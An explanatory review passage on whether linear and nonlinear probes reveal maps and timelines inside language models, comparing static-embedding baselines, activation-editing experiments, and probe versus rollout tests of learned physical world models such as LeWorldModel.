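Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model locates a place by combining reference points at several scales, such as continents, countries and neighbourhoods. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) looked for these features in Llama-2-7B, using 29,503 works and 17,381 US places from the same data sets.

An ordinary probe predicts the year itself, whereas Modell's method looks for the smooth function of the year that a weighted sum of activations predicts best. It then looks for the next best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For release dates, the best function was almost the year itself. For US places, the best function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude, so the layer encodes that function of location more precisely than the usual coordinates.

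Modell then rotated the functions to make each one close to zero over most of its range. Five rotated time functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many of 32 location functions were each concentrated on a single US state. This fits the conjecture of regional features, but the rotation favours functions concentrated on a small range or area, so it would tend to produce such a pattern. The separation of decades was also far from sharp, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.44 for the five time functions.

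### Changing a time neuron

None of these scores shows whether the model uses the information. To investigate this, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for individual neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's weights. They found neurons that closely tracked location or date across every type of name in a data set. The model's training did not use coordinates or date labels as targets, so the probe cannot have created these neurons.

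One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They fixed the neuron at a range of values and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Changing this neuron alone could change the model's prediction for each of the three works they tested. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons from the same layer.

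The experiment shows that later computations depend on a neuron aligned with the date probe. It used only three famous works and did not test the probe's whole direction, which combines thousands of activation coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark also did not try to change where the model places a city by altering a space neuron.

They set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, most of these passages came just before the name of a climate type. For the other, many came just before the word "Europe". Both results make sense for neurons that encode location. For the time neurons, the next word was usually part of a song or album title, and it was a year in only a few passages. These neurons may therefore do more than encode dates. The results cover only the ten worst passages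 for each neuron, so they do not show how important the neurons are on average.

### Changing the directions that a regression finds

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested regression directions instead of single neurons. They asked Llama-2-13B about six numeric properties, including birth year, death year, latitude and longitude, using about 1,000 well-known people or places for each property. They used the model's answers as regression targets, whether or not the answers were correct. They applied partial least squares, a regression method that finds a small number of directions in which the activations vary together with the target. Seven directions predicted the stated birth years with an R² of 0.91. The best R² was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation. Controls with shuffled targets found no predictive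 directions.

They then added different amounts of each direction to the activations for new people and places and asked the question again. The unedited model correctly answered that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Edits along one direction changed this answer to years ranging from 1880 to 2012, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the size of the edit and the year. Edits along several other directions also shifted the year, so the information is not confined to a single direction.

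However, the answers moved in jumps and were sometimes implausible. Moderate edits along one direction gave 1619, and larger ones gave 1815. Edits changed the answer for the population of the German town of Zittau from 40,000 to as little as 12,000 or as much as 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the world. The directions clearly influence the output, but the size of an edit does not reliably predict how much the answer will change.

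Modell tried to steer the model's answers towards specific years. He fitted a curve in three dimensions of the activation space, with one point for each release date. He then multiplied the vector for a target year by 100 and added it to the activation at the end of a work's title. He repeated this at every layer for 1,400 works and measured the probability that the model would give a year within two years of the target. The edits worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on when the work came out, and had no effect from about layer 20 onwards.

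Probes still predict the release date well in those later layers. Changing the title's activation there probably comes too late, because the model has already copied the relevant information to later tokens. So changing the activation in the layer where a probe scores best may not affect the answer. Even in the layers where steering worked best, it was only partly successful, although the model still nearly always answered with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

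### A causal test of location

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether changing a city's encoded location affects what the model does next. They fitted probes to city names in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, each with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark, they found that nonlinear probes consistently did better than linear ones, especially for GPT-Neo. Both results could be right, because the two studies used different models, data and activations. Chen and colleagues, for example, averaged the activations over all the input tokens.

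To edit an activation, they calculated which small change would bring the probe's prediction closer to the city's true coordinates, made that change, and repeated the process. A separate classifier then predicted the city's country from the model's last layer. Its accuracy rose when the edits brought the probe's prediction closer to the true coordinates, fell when they pushed it away, and did not change when the edits were random noise. Editing Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and China, but not by enough to change the country it predicted.

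The Tokyo result is good evidence that the edits affect location in particular, because the edits moved the scores towards the right continent. But Chen and colleagues trained the classifier themselves, so this test does not show that GPT-Neo uses the same information to produce text.

Their next experiment tested GPT-Neo's own predictions by having it complete a sentence saying which country a city is in. Edits towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while edits away from them reduced it from around 50% to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best possible performance, so extra information could not help much.

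The collapse may not be due to the change in location. If the probe uses squared error, each step is proportional to the remaining error, so steps towards the true location shrink while steps away from it keep growing. Eighty growing steps could push the activation far outside the model's normal range, which might ruin any prediction. Edits of the same size in random directions would show whether location was responsible, but Chen and colleagues report no such control for this experiment. The evidence would be more convincing if GPT-Neo named Argentina after an edit that moved Tokyo's encoded location to Buenos Aires.

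### Time and place in text embeddings

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found axes such as latitude in text embeddings, which summarise a whole text as one vector, without fitting a regression. To find the latitude axis, they took pairs of places at opposite extremes, subtracted one embedding from the other and added up the differences. They then ranked other places by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and this axis. Because it uses only two pairs of places, the method is far less able to memorise a map than a probe with thousands of weights.

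For well-known places embedded by a Google model, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. Feuerstein and colleagues then tested whether the model represents longitude as a straight line or a loop. They divided cities into three stretches and made a separate axis for each. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.85 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan.

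Longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the Pacific. If the embeddings encoded longitude along a single straight line, Los Angeles would be farther from Tokyo than Manhattan is, and the American cities would come out in reverse order. The high τ in the Pacific result is good evidence against such a line, and Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that the model represents longitude nonlinearly, perhaps as a circle. The result does not establish a circle, since it only requires west-coast cities to resemble Tokyo more than east-coast cities do. Linear longitude probes can still score well because few places are near the 180° meridian.

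For dates, Feuerstein and colleagues used US State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 and daily news from 2020 to 2025. The axes ordered texts well between the dates used to define them but did not extend reliably to earlier or later dates. They conclude that the axes reflect changes in what people were writing about rather than a universal representation of time. This supports the cautious reading of the results on held-out centuries, most of which also had training data from both earlier and later dates.

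### Newer models

Studies of newer models mostly address different questions from Gurnee and Tegmark's. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examines years written in the prompt, as in "In 1850, there", rather than dates the model has to recall. It searched OLMo2-7B for a small set of directions along which replacing one year's values with another's would change the tense of the model's next verb. In early layers, values taken from four-digit numbers that were not years changed the tense in more than 90% of cases. The directions there seem to encode any number that looks like a year, so a successful date probe in those layers may not be evidence of a concept of time.

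Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, probed gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B for coordinates within Los Angeles and London. They first trained the models to describe locations, using text from Airbnb listings. They supplied each location as written coordinates, a code for an area, or a vector designed to preserve distances. MLP probes predicted coordinates more accurately after this training, and the distance-preserving vectors often worked at least as well as written coordinates. Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors help the models organise places spatially. But they did not compare linear with nonlinear probes, so the results do not show whether the models encode location linearly. The improvement also came from extra training on locations, so it reveals little about what the models had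 learned from ordinary text.

A linear probe can also fail to predict a quantity computed from coordinates, even when the coordinates themselves are easy to recover. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) found that linear probes could recover the coordinates of places but predicted the distance between two places with an R² of only 0.20. Distance, like speed, is not a weighted sum of the coordinates it is computed from, so the low score is compatible with an accurate linear map.

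## How much of the map and timeline word statistics already supply

Names of places in one region tend to occur near the same words, and so do names of people from one era. Texts about Mozambique, for example, probably mention dengue fever more often than texts about Norway. Training a language model to predict text therefore encourages similar activations for neighbouring places and for contemporaries, and a probe can turn those similarities into coordinates and dates. To measure how well probes can do with word associations alone, Barenholtz repeated part of Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment with static embeddings in place of Llama-2's activations.

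### The same probes on static embeddings

Barenholtz used the same world places and historical figures, the same training and test split, and ridge regression. He tested three widely used sets of static embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, which give each word a fixed vector of 300 numbers. For a name of several words, he averaged the vectors, which discards word order.

These averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with 0.42 to 0.57. Barenholtz's own probes on Llama-2-7B scored 0.88 and 0.78. Most of the gap comes from processing in the model's layers. When he averaged Llama-2's vectors for the tokens of each name before any processing, the scores were no better than those of the static embeddings. The larger number of weights in the Llama-2 probes does not explain the gap, because reducing the model's activations to 300 principal components lowered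 the scores by at most 0.02.

The probes might be using similarities between place names and other words, some of which had GloVe vectors closer to those of place names towards one side of the map. Names of eastern places were more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places were more similar to the names of American universities. Towards the south, the words included "mozambican" and "dengue". None of these words gives a coordinate, but a single word's similarity to the place names could have a correlation of up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude.

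Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz added a second baseline, Wikipedia2Vec. Its entity vectors are also static, but each belongs to one Wikipedia article, and so to one particular place or person. Each vector is trained to predict the words around links to its article and the other articles linked with it. The table compares representations on the held-out items that have an entity vector.

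| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
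| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For year of death, the entity vectors' R² is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. A date probe can therefore reach an R² of 0.8 without any processing of context.

Barenholtz acknowledges that the entity vectors have two advantages over the language models. The experimenter looks up the right article for each name, whereas a language model is given only the name. Wikipedia2Vec was also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the data sets. Entity vectors also exist for only 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and every method predicts these more accurately. On places without an entity vector, Llama-2's R² falls to about 0.70. The comparison shows that fixed associations can support an accurate probe once it is known which entity a name refers to. It does not show that Llama-2 contains nothing beyond such associations, and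 Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack an internal map.

### What the language model adds

Llama-2's advantage over the entity vectors on places looks much larger in median error than in R². Its median error is 758 kilometres, 69% below the entity vectors' 2,448 kilometres, but its root-mean-square error in degrees is only about 30% lower. R² understates the difference in typical error because it depends heavily on the worst errors.

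Barenholtz argues that most of the advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. An oracle that assigns each place the mean coordinates of its country has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, and one that assigns each person the mean year of death for their century scores 1.00 after rounding. Both beat Llama-2. Llama-2's within-group correlations are low, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude within countries, and 0.12 for year of death within centuries.

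The narrow range within each group lowers these correlations by itself, and we can calculate by how much. For a well-calibrated linear probe, the slope of predictions against true values is R², and the scatter around that line has a variance of R²(1 − R²) times the target's variance. If a share 1 − η² of the target's variance is within groups and the scatter is unrelated to the groups, the expected within-group correlation is

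r = √[R²(1 − η²) / (R²(1 − η²) + 1 − R²)]

For Llama-2 and year of death, R² is 0.78 and η² is 0.996, so r should be about 0.12. The table compares this calculation with Barenholtz's measurements.

| Model | Year of death, expected / measured | Latitude, expected / measured | Longitude, expected / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.12 |
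| Llama-2-7B | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.23 |

For year of death, a smooth timeline with the same overall error would also produce the low correlation, since a probe that typically misses by almost a century cannot order people within one. The low correlation is therefore no evidence that the probe sorts people by century. For places, the measured correlations are clearly below the expected ones. This supports Barenholtz's account of the map, because the probes are better at finding the country than their precision within countries would suggest.

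However, Llama-2's activations contain more detail about places than the ordinary probe extracts. Barenholtz removed everything a place's country could linearly predict from the activations and fitted a new probe to the remainder. Its overall R² was about zero, but its within-country correlations rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The ordinary probe probably misses this detail because differences between countries account for nearly all of the squared error it minimises. When he also removed whatever GloVe could linearly predict beyond the country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. GloVe's averaged word vectors therefore account for some, but not most, of the within-country detail.

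### Holding out continents and periods

Barenholtz also held out each of five continents in turn, and each of five periods with equal numbers of deaths. He pooled the predictions for all the held-out groups and calculated one R² for each target.

| Input to the probe | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
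| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |

No representation located an unseen continent better than a constant guess would. Llama-2's median longitude error for the Americas was 153°. An eastward error of that size would put Chicago in central Asia, near the middle of the remaining training data.

Holding out the Americas is a much harder test than holding out countries, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, because those countries usually had neighbours in the training data. Without the Americas, the training data has hardly any places far west of Europe and Africa. The probe's failure is good evidence against a single straight longitude axis for the whole world, but weaker evidence against a globe-like encoding. Testing for a globe-like encoding would require repeating the test with x, y and z coordinates as targets.

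Probes date deaths more accurately when the held-out period has training data both before and after it. For the three middle periods, between 1151 and 1814, Llama-2's median errors were 97 to 133 years, compared with 101 years on a random split. The error rose to 509 years for deaths up to 1150 and 337 years for deaths from 1815 onwards. GloVe's errors were larger in every period but followed the same pattern. The language models do somewhat better overall, but probes on either representation can only fill gaps in the timeline, not reliably extend it.

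### Why word counts produce circles, curves and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why a probe can find coordinates in word statistics at all. Their starting point is how often two words occur near each other. Let q be the number of times as often as chance that this happens. They measure the association between the words as

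M = 2(q − 1)/(q + 1)

which is close to ln q. It is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that attract each other. Algorithms such as Word2Vec approximately choose vectors whose inner products reproduce these associations.

The main assumption is that the association between two months, years or places depends only on the distance between them. January and March should be as strongly associated as June and August. A small invented example with four months shows what follows. Suppose that each month occurs near itself 2.33 times as often as chance, near the month three months away 1.22 times as often, and near the opposite month exactly as often as chance. The associations M are then 0.8, 0.2 and 0:

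| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **January** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **April** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **July** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **October** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table, the patterns that it only rescales, are always waves. Multiplying the table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), so the pattern's eigenvalue is 0.8. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) also has an eigenvalue of 0.8, and the faster wave (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of 0.4. The fourth eigenvector is constant, and subtracting the average vector removes it.

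To obtain the embeddings, we scale each pattern to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue:

| Month | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |
| April | 0 | 0.63 | −0.32 |
| July | −0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |
| October | 0 | −0.63 | −0.32 |

The first two coordinates put the months on a circle in calendar order, although the calculation used only word counts. The third moves alternate months up and down, which bends the circle into a saddle.

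A linear probe can now try to predict the month number (1, 4, 7 or 10). With the first two coordinates, its best predictions are 2.5, 2.5, 8.5 and 8.5, which gives an R² of 0.8. Adding the third makes every prediction exact, but the perfect score means little here because three coordinates and a constant can fit any four numbers. The example is useful because it shows how the faster wave supplies detail that the slower ones lack.

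The same thing happens with many words. Karkada and colleagues derive a circle for the twelve months, an open curve for years, which do not repeat, and a curved sheet for places. The largest principal components are slow waves, which distinguish early from late or east from west. Each smaller component adds a faster wave, and the probe combines these waves to approximate a straight line, as a Fourier series does. In an idealised case with evenly spaced words, the best probe's squared error is at most roughly proportional to 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of components. Halving this limit takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. This gives another explanation for Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a few components roughly ordered the names, while accurate coordinates needed many more.

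Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on word embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In both, months formed a circle and years formed a rippled curve. In the word embeddings, the curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, where the many articles about them break the assumption that only the distance between years matters. For the 48 contiguous US states, the largest patterns varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts. But the proofs apply only to word embeddings, so the evidence that the same cause operates in language models is that the shapes are similar.

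They also deleted all information about which months occur near each other. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also varies with the season, and their associations with the months are enough to restore the order. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle therefore reflects a variable, the time of year, that affects many words at once.

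### A rival to a world model, or the way to one

In *muddles about models*, a response to Gurnee and Tegmark's paper, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats word statistics as a rival explanation. He argues that a correlation between where cities are and what people write about them is no substitute for a map. He also points out that older methods had recovered geography from text long before, and that the decoded map put dozens of cities in the Atlantic. Barenholtz's results considerably strengthen the point about older methods, because they use the same places and the same type of probe as Gurnee and Tegmark's.

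The cities predicted to lie in the Atlantic are weaker evidence, because least squares pulls predictions towards the average. If R² is 0.9 and the average longitude is around 10° east, the average prediction for places at New York's longitude of 74° west would be about 66° west, several hundred kilometres out to sea.

Another reading is that word statistics are how a model learns about the world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described text as "a projection of the world" from which a network learns a usable representation. The experiment with the deleted months gives this reading some support. "Ski" and "December" occur together because people ski in winter, so an embedding that recovers the calendar from such words has learned something real about the world. Karkada and colleagues make the stronger claim that the resulting shapes are a form of perceptual grounding learned from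 text alone.

These readings are compatible about where the information comes from, but they differ over what a representation must do to count as a model of the world. If distances between activations only need to resemble distances on the ground, then static embeddings contain a rough map and Llama-2 contains a better one. Barenholtz's control then compares two maps and gives no reason to dismiss either. If a model of the world must also support new inferences, a high probe score is not enough to show that either system has one.

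In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell notes that the term "world model" has no agreed definition and describes a scale, proposed by Jacob Andreas, that runs from a table of memorised answers through a map and an orrery (a moving model of the planets) to a full simulator. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. Mitchell classes the spatial patterns in word embeddings and in models trained on place names as maps. Even a perfect score from a coordinate probe therefore would not show whether a language model can predict how anything changes.

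### Tests that could separate them

Barenholtz recommends reporting every probe result next to the result for static embeddings of the same items. He also proposes testing items whose stated location or date conflicts with what their names suggest. An experimenter could invent a town called San Pedro and write one sentence that puts it "near Oslo, not Madrid" and another that puts it "near Madrid, not Oslo". Both sentences contain the same words, so their averaged static vectors are identical. If a probe trained on real places locates the town differently for each sentence, the difference must come from the model's processing of the sentence. The model might still only copy Oslo's associations to San Pedro. Putting the town 500 kilometres west of Madrid would be a stricter test, because if the model only copied Madrid's associations, the probe would place the town in Madrid.

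Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted by Marcus, proposed asking the model for distances from the cities that the probe misplaces. If the model uses the decoded positions, its answers should contain the same errors. Davis expected they would not. A match would be strong evidence that the model uses the map, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret because some of the errors come from the probe rather than the activations. A more informative test would be to change a city's encoded location and check whether its distances, nearest neighbours and time zone all change consistently.

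Researchers can also train models on text without words that hint at location. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) describes small transformers that were given only arbitrary codes for 5,075 real cities and the answers to geometric questions about them, such as the distance between two of them. Linear probes recovered the coordinates from models trained on most of the seven types of question. In the model trained on all seven, the largest principal components already resembled a world map. The models had no currencies, languages or climates to associate with the cities, so a decodable map does not require such associations. But the answers in the training data came directly from the coordinates, which makes them far more informative about location than ordinary text.

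Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task model on one type of question about them. Training on angle questions also improved its answers about the new cities on other tasks, but training on distance questions did not. A model can therefore have a decodable map and still fail to place a new city on it in a way that works for every task.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested whether an accurate map causes better performance. They divided the cities into the Americas and the rest of the world, trained models on a new type of angle question within each group, and tested them on questions that combined the two groups. Accuracy was 0.17. Adding each city's true coordinates to the activations throughout training raised it to 0.90, while adding shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17, so the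 improvement depended on the correct geometry. When the original training data never related the two groups, the models learned two separate maps, and later training on the missing relations did not join them properly.

Yang and Park also trained 278 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Only 15 did well on the combined questions after further training. Seven of those 15 had linear-probe scores in the top tenth before that training, so the probe score helped predict which models could use their map for a new task, but not reliably.

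## Positions and velocities in learned world models

A world model of a physical scene has to predict how the scene changes, and an experimenter can check its predictions against what happens next. A probe for the coordinates of cities cannot show whether a network predicts change, because cities don't move.

### How a latent world model predicts and plans

A latent world model can make predictions without generating images. An encoder turns each observation o into a latent z, and a predictor turns the latent and an action a into a prediction of the next latent:

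zₜ = encoder(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = predictor(zₜ, aₜ)

The hat marks a predicted latent. In a rollout, the model predicts several steps ahead by feeding each predicted latent back into the predictor with the next action.

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder and predictor together on recorded video frames and actions, using latents of 192 numbers. The main training loss is the squared distance between the predicted latent and the latent that the encoder produces for the actual next frame. On its own, this loss has a useless solution in which the encoder gives every frame the same latent, making prediction trivial. To prevent this, another loss projects the latents onto 1,024 random directions and penalises departures from a standard normal distribution along each one.

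The model can then plan a route to a goal given as a picture. The planner samples 300 action sequences and rolls out each one. It keeps the 30 whose final latents are closest to the latent of the goal picture, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. This works only if the latents contain the position, the predictor updates them correctly, and the distance between latents reflects the distance left to travel. A position probe tests only the first of these conditions.

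### Accurate positions and uneven planning

Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks. In TwoRoom, a dot moves between two rooms through a door; in Push-T, a dot pushes a T-shaped block; and in OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values.

| Task | Target | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Dot position | 0.996 | 1.000 |
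| Push-T | Dot position | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Push-T | Block position | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Push-T | Block angle | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| OGBench-Cube | Position of the arm's tip | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| OGBench-Cube | Joint velocities | 0.095 | 0.386 |

The probes recover positions well and velocities poorly. On TwoRoom, the simplest task, LeWorldModel reached only about 87% of its goals, while competing methods reached 97% to 100%. Yet LeWorldModel had the same linear-probe correlation as PLDM, one of those competitors, at 0.996. DINO-WM, another competitor, planned better than LeWorldModel with a correlation of only 0.824. Maes and colleagues conclude that the predictor or the planning procedure probably caused LeWorldModel's lower success rate, since its latents are no less informative than PLDM's.

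Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reimplemented LeWorldModel and trained it on TwoRoom. A ridge probe predicted position on held-out frames with an R² of 0.9977 (a correlation of 0.9988). Another linear probe received the latents of two successive frames and predicted the sum of the actions taken between them with an R² of 0.929. The dot's displacement in TwoRoom is that sum multiplied by a fixed speed, so the latents contain nearly all the information needed for prediction in linear form.

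The predictor in this first version still failed. LeWorldModel predicts five time steps ahead at once, but Singh's program gave it only one of the five actions. The movement implied by that action was typically wrong by 25.6 units, although the dot moved only about 13.3 units in five steps. Singh corrected this and three other details of data processing that the published configuration files omit. The prediction error on held-out data fell from 0.306 to 0.0086, but the R² of the position probe hardly changed, from 0.9977 to 0.9971, so the probe could not have distinguished the failed model from the working one.

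The distance to the goal affected the results even more. Each attempt starts from one frame of a recorded episode, and the goal is a later frame of the same episode. Singh compared the corrected model, one trained before the corrections, and the model that Maes and colleagues had released. Prediction error is relative to the error from assuming that nothing moves, so lower is better. Each percentage comes from 50 attempts.

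| Model | Prediction error | Goal 25 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For near goals, models that predicted more accurately succeeded more often, although with so few attempts the difference between 84% and 94% could be chance. For distant goals, the least accurate model did best by far. The other two tended to overshoot, and with 50 steps they finished farther from the goal on average than random actions did. According to Singh, the paper's appendix specifies goals 100 frames ahead, but the released code specifies 25, as does one version of the appendix. Only the 25-frame setting reproduces the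 reported 87%.

Singh suggests that an accurate predictor may lead the planner to choose extreme actions, because the planner scores each sequence only by where it ends. This is untested, and another possible explanation is that the least accurate model's predictor received a single frame, while the others received three. All of Singh's models also come from a single random seed.

Singh also tested whether the failures occur because distance between latents ignores the wall, which would make a goal just behind it look close. The test used 110 pairs of goals at matched distances, one in the same room as the dot and the other in the next room. The earlier model reached 79% of the goals in the same room and 40% of those in the next. But the gap shrank from 39 to 13 points when Singh corrected the scale of the actions given to that model, and the corrected model did slightly better on goals in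 the next room. The wall therefore does not explain the failures in general. It remains unclear what limits planning to distant goals in TwoRoom, but it is not a lack of information about position.

A probe can also miss a problem with the images a model receives. For three training runs, Singh tested planning in a simplified copy of TwoRoom that looked almost the same to a person. Planning was worse than random, but the position probe still had an R² of about 0.99 because Singh tested it on frames from the original. Latents from the copy's frames were 25 times as far from the nearest training latent as training latents were from each other.

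### Latent rollout consistency

None of these probes checks whether a rollout ends at the right latent. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure this with latent rollout consistency (LRC). They start a rollout at the beginning of each test episode and give the model the actions that were actually taken. After H steps, they compare the predicted latent with the one the encoder produces from the real observations:

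LRC(H) = R² of ẑ_H as a prediction of z_H

They calculate this variance-weighted R² across episodes.

In the ball example, suppose that the latent is the ball's position and that the predictor adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 marks at every step. With balls spread evenly along the track, LRC is 0.995 after one step, but the errors accumulate, so it falls to 0.86 after 30 steps and 0.52 after 100. A position probe fitted to encoded latents would score 1 throughout, because those latents don't contain the predictor's errors.

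Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider produced this failure in a simulation of CartPole, in which a cart must swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. They planned with the true simulator instead of a learned model and added increasing noise to its predictions. Linear and MLP probes both kept an R² of 1, while LRC and the reward fell together. They repeated the test after applying the invertible transformation that only the MLP probe can undo, and again neither probe's score followed the reward.

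Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then left the dynamics exact and put the noise in the encoder. LRC collapsed because the rollout amplified small errors in the starting state, but probe scores stayed good and reward could stay high. LRC therefore cannot replace measuring reward either. It can also be high for a useless model, because an encoder that discards everything hard to predict leaves latents that are easy to predict but may not contain the state. They therefore call a model faithful only if its rollouts agree with the encoder and different states always have different latents. They use probes as evidence for the second condition, although a good probe score cannot prove it.

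### Three world models on three simple tasks

The main experiment covered three world models with different training objectives. DreamerV3, which has a recurrent memory, learns to reconstruct its observations and earn reward. TD-MPC2 learns from reward without reconstructing observations, and LeWorldModel uses neither reward nor reconstruction. The tasks were CartPole, Pendulum (swinging a single pendulum upright) and Reacher (moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target). Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each model separately on images and on the true state, with four random seeds for each combination.

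They fitted MLP probes to the latents and expressed each error as a percentage of the shuffled-target control's error. Position errors were between 0% and 7% in most conditions, for models trained on either pictures or true states. Velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22% and were much larger for models trained on pictures. Even 22% corresponds to an R² of about 0.95 under the assumptions given earlier, so these scores alone would suggest that the models represent both quantities well.

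The rollouts were much less accurate. To find out how much of the inaccuracy was due to velocity, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained more CartPole models on images and the true velocities. During testing, these models received the velocities only at the start and then had to predict without them. The table gives the CartPole results, with LRC as a percentage.

| Model | Input | Velocity error | LRC after 10 steps |
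|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Pictures | 9.5% | 63.8% |
| DreamerV3 | Pictures and velocities | 8.1% | 37.9% |
| DreamerV3 | True state | 2.3% | 95.2% |
| TD-MPC2 | Pictures | 11.5% | 29.6% |
| TD-MPC2 | Pictures and velocities | 1.9% | 80.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| LeWorldModel | Pictures | 10.2% | 96.7% |
| LeWorldModel | Pictures and velocities | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 0.7% | 100.0% |

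TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel had nearly the same velocity error with pictures, but one had an LRC of 29.6% and the other 96.7%, a difference the probe scores would not have revealed. Adding velocities greatly improved TD-MPC2's rollouts, so poor velocity information was a large part of its problem. DreamerV3's rollouts got worse, perhaps because the part of the model that predicts during a rollout never receives the velocities directly.

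Better rollouts did not reliably lead to higher reward. With a single frame and the true velocities, TD-MPC2 earned 865, close to the 878 it earned from true states, although its LRC was only 5% after 30 steps. An agent can succeed with poor rollouts because it receives a new observation at each step, and because its other networks, which choose actions or estimate future reward, may contain the information that the predictor lacks. LeWorldModel has no such networks, and adding velocities raised its reward only from 151 to 178, compared with 757 from true states. Its rollouts were accurate for 30 steps, but swinging the pole up takes longer than that.

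Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. Their evidence supports this conclusion well for the models trained on pictures. The conclusion seems too strong for LeWorldModel on CartPole with true states, which had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps and counted as solving the task.

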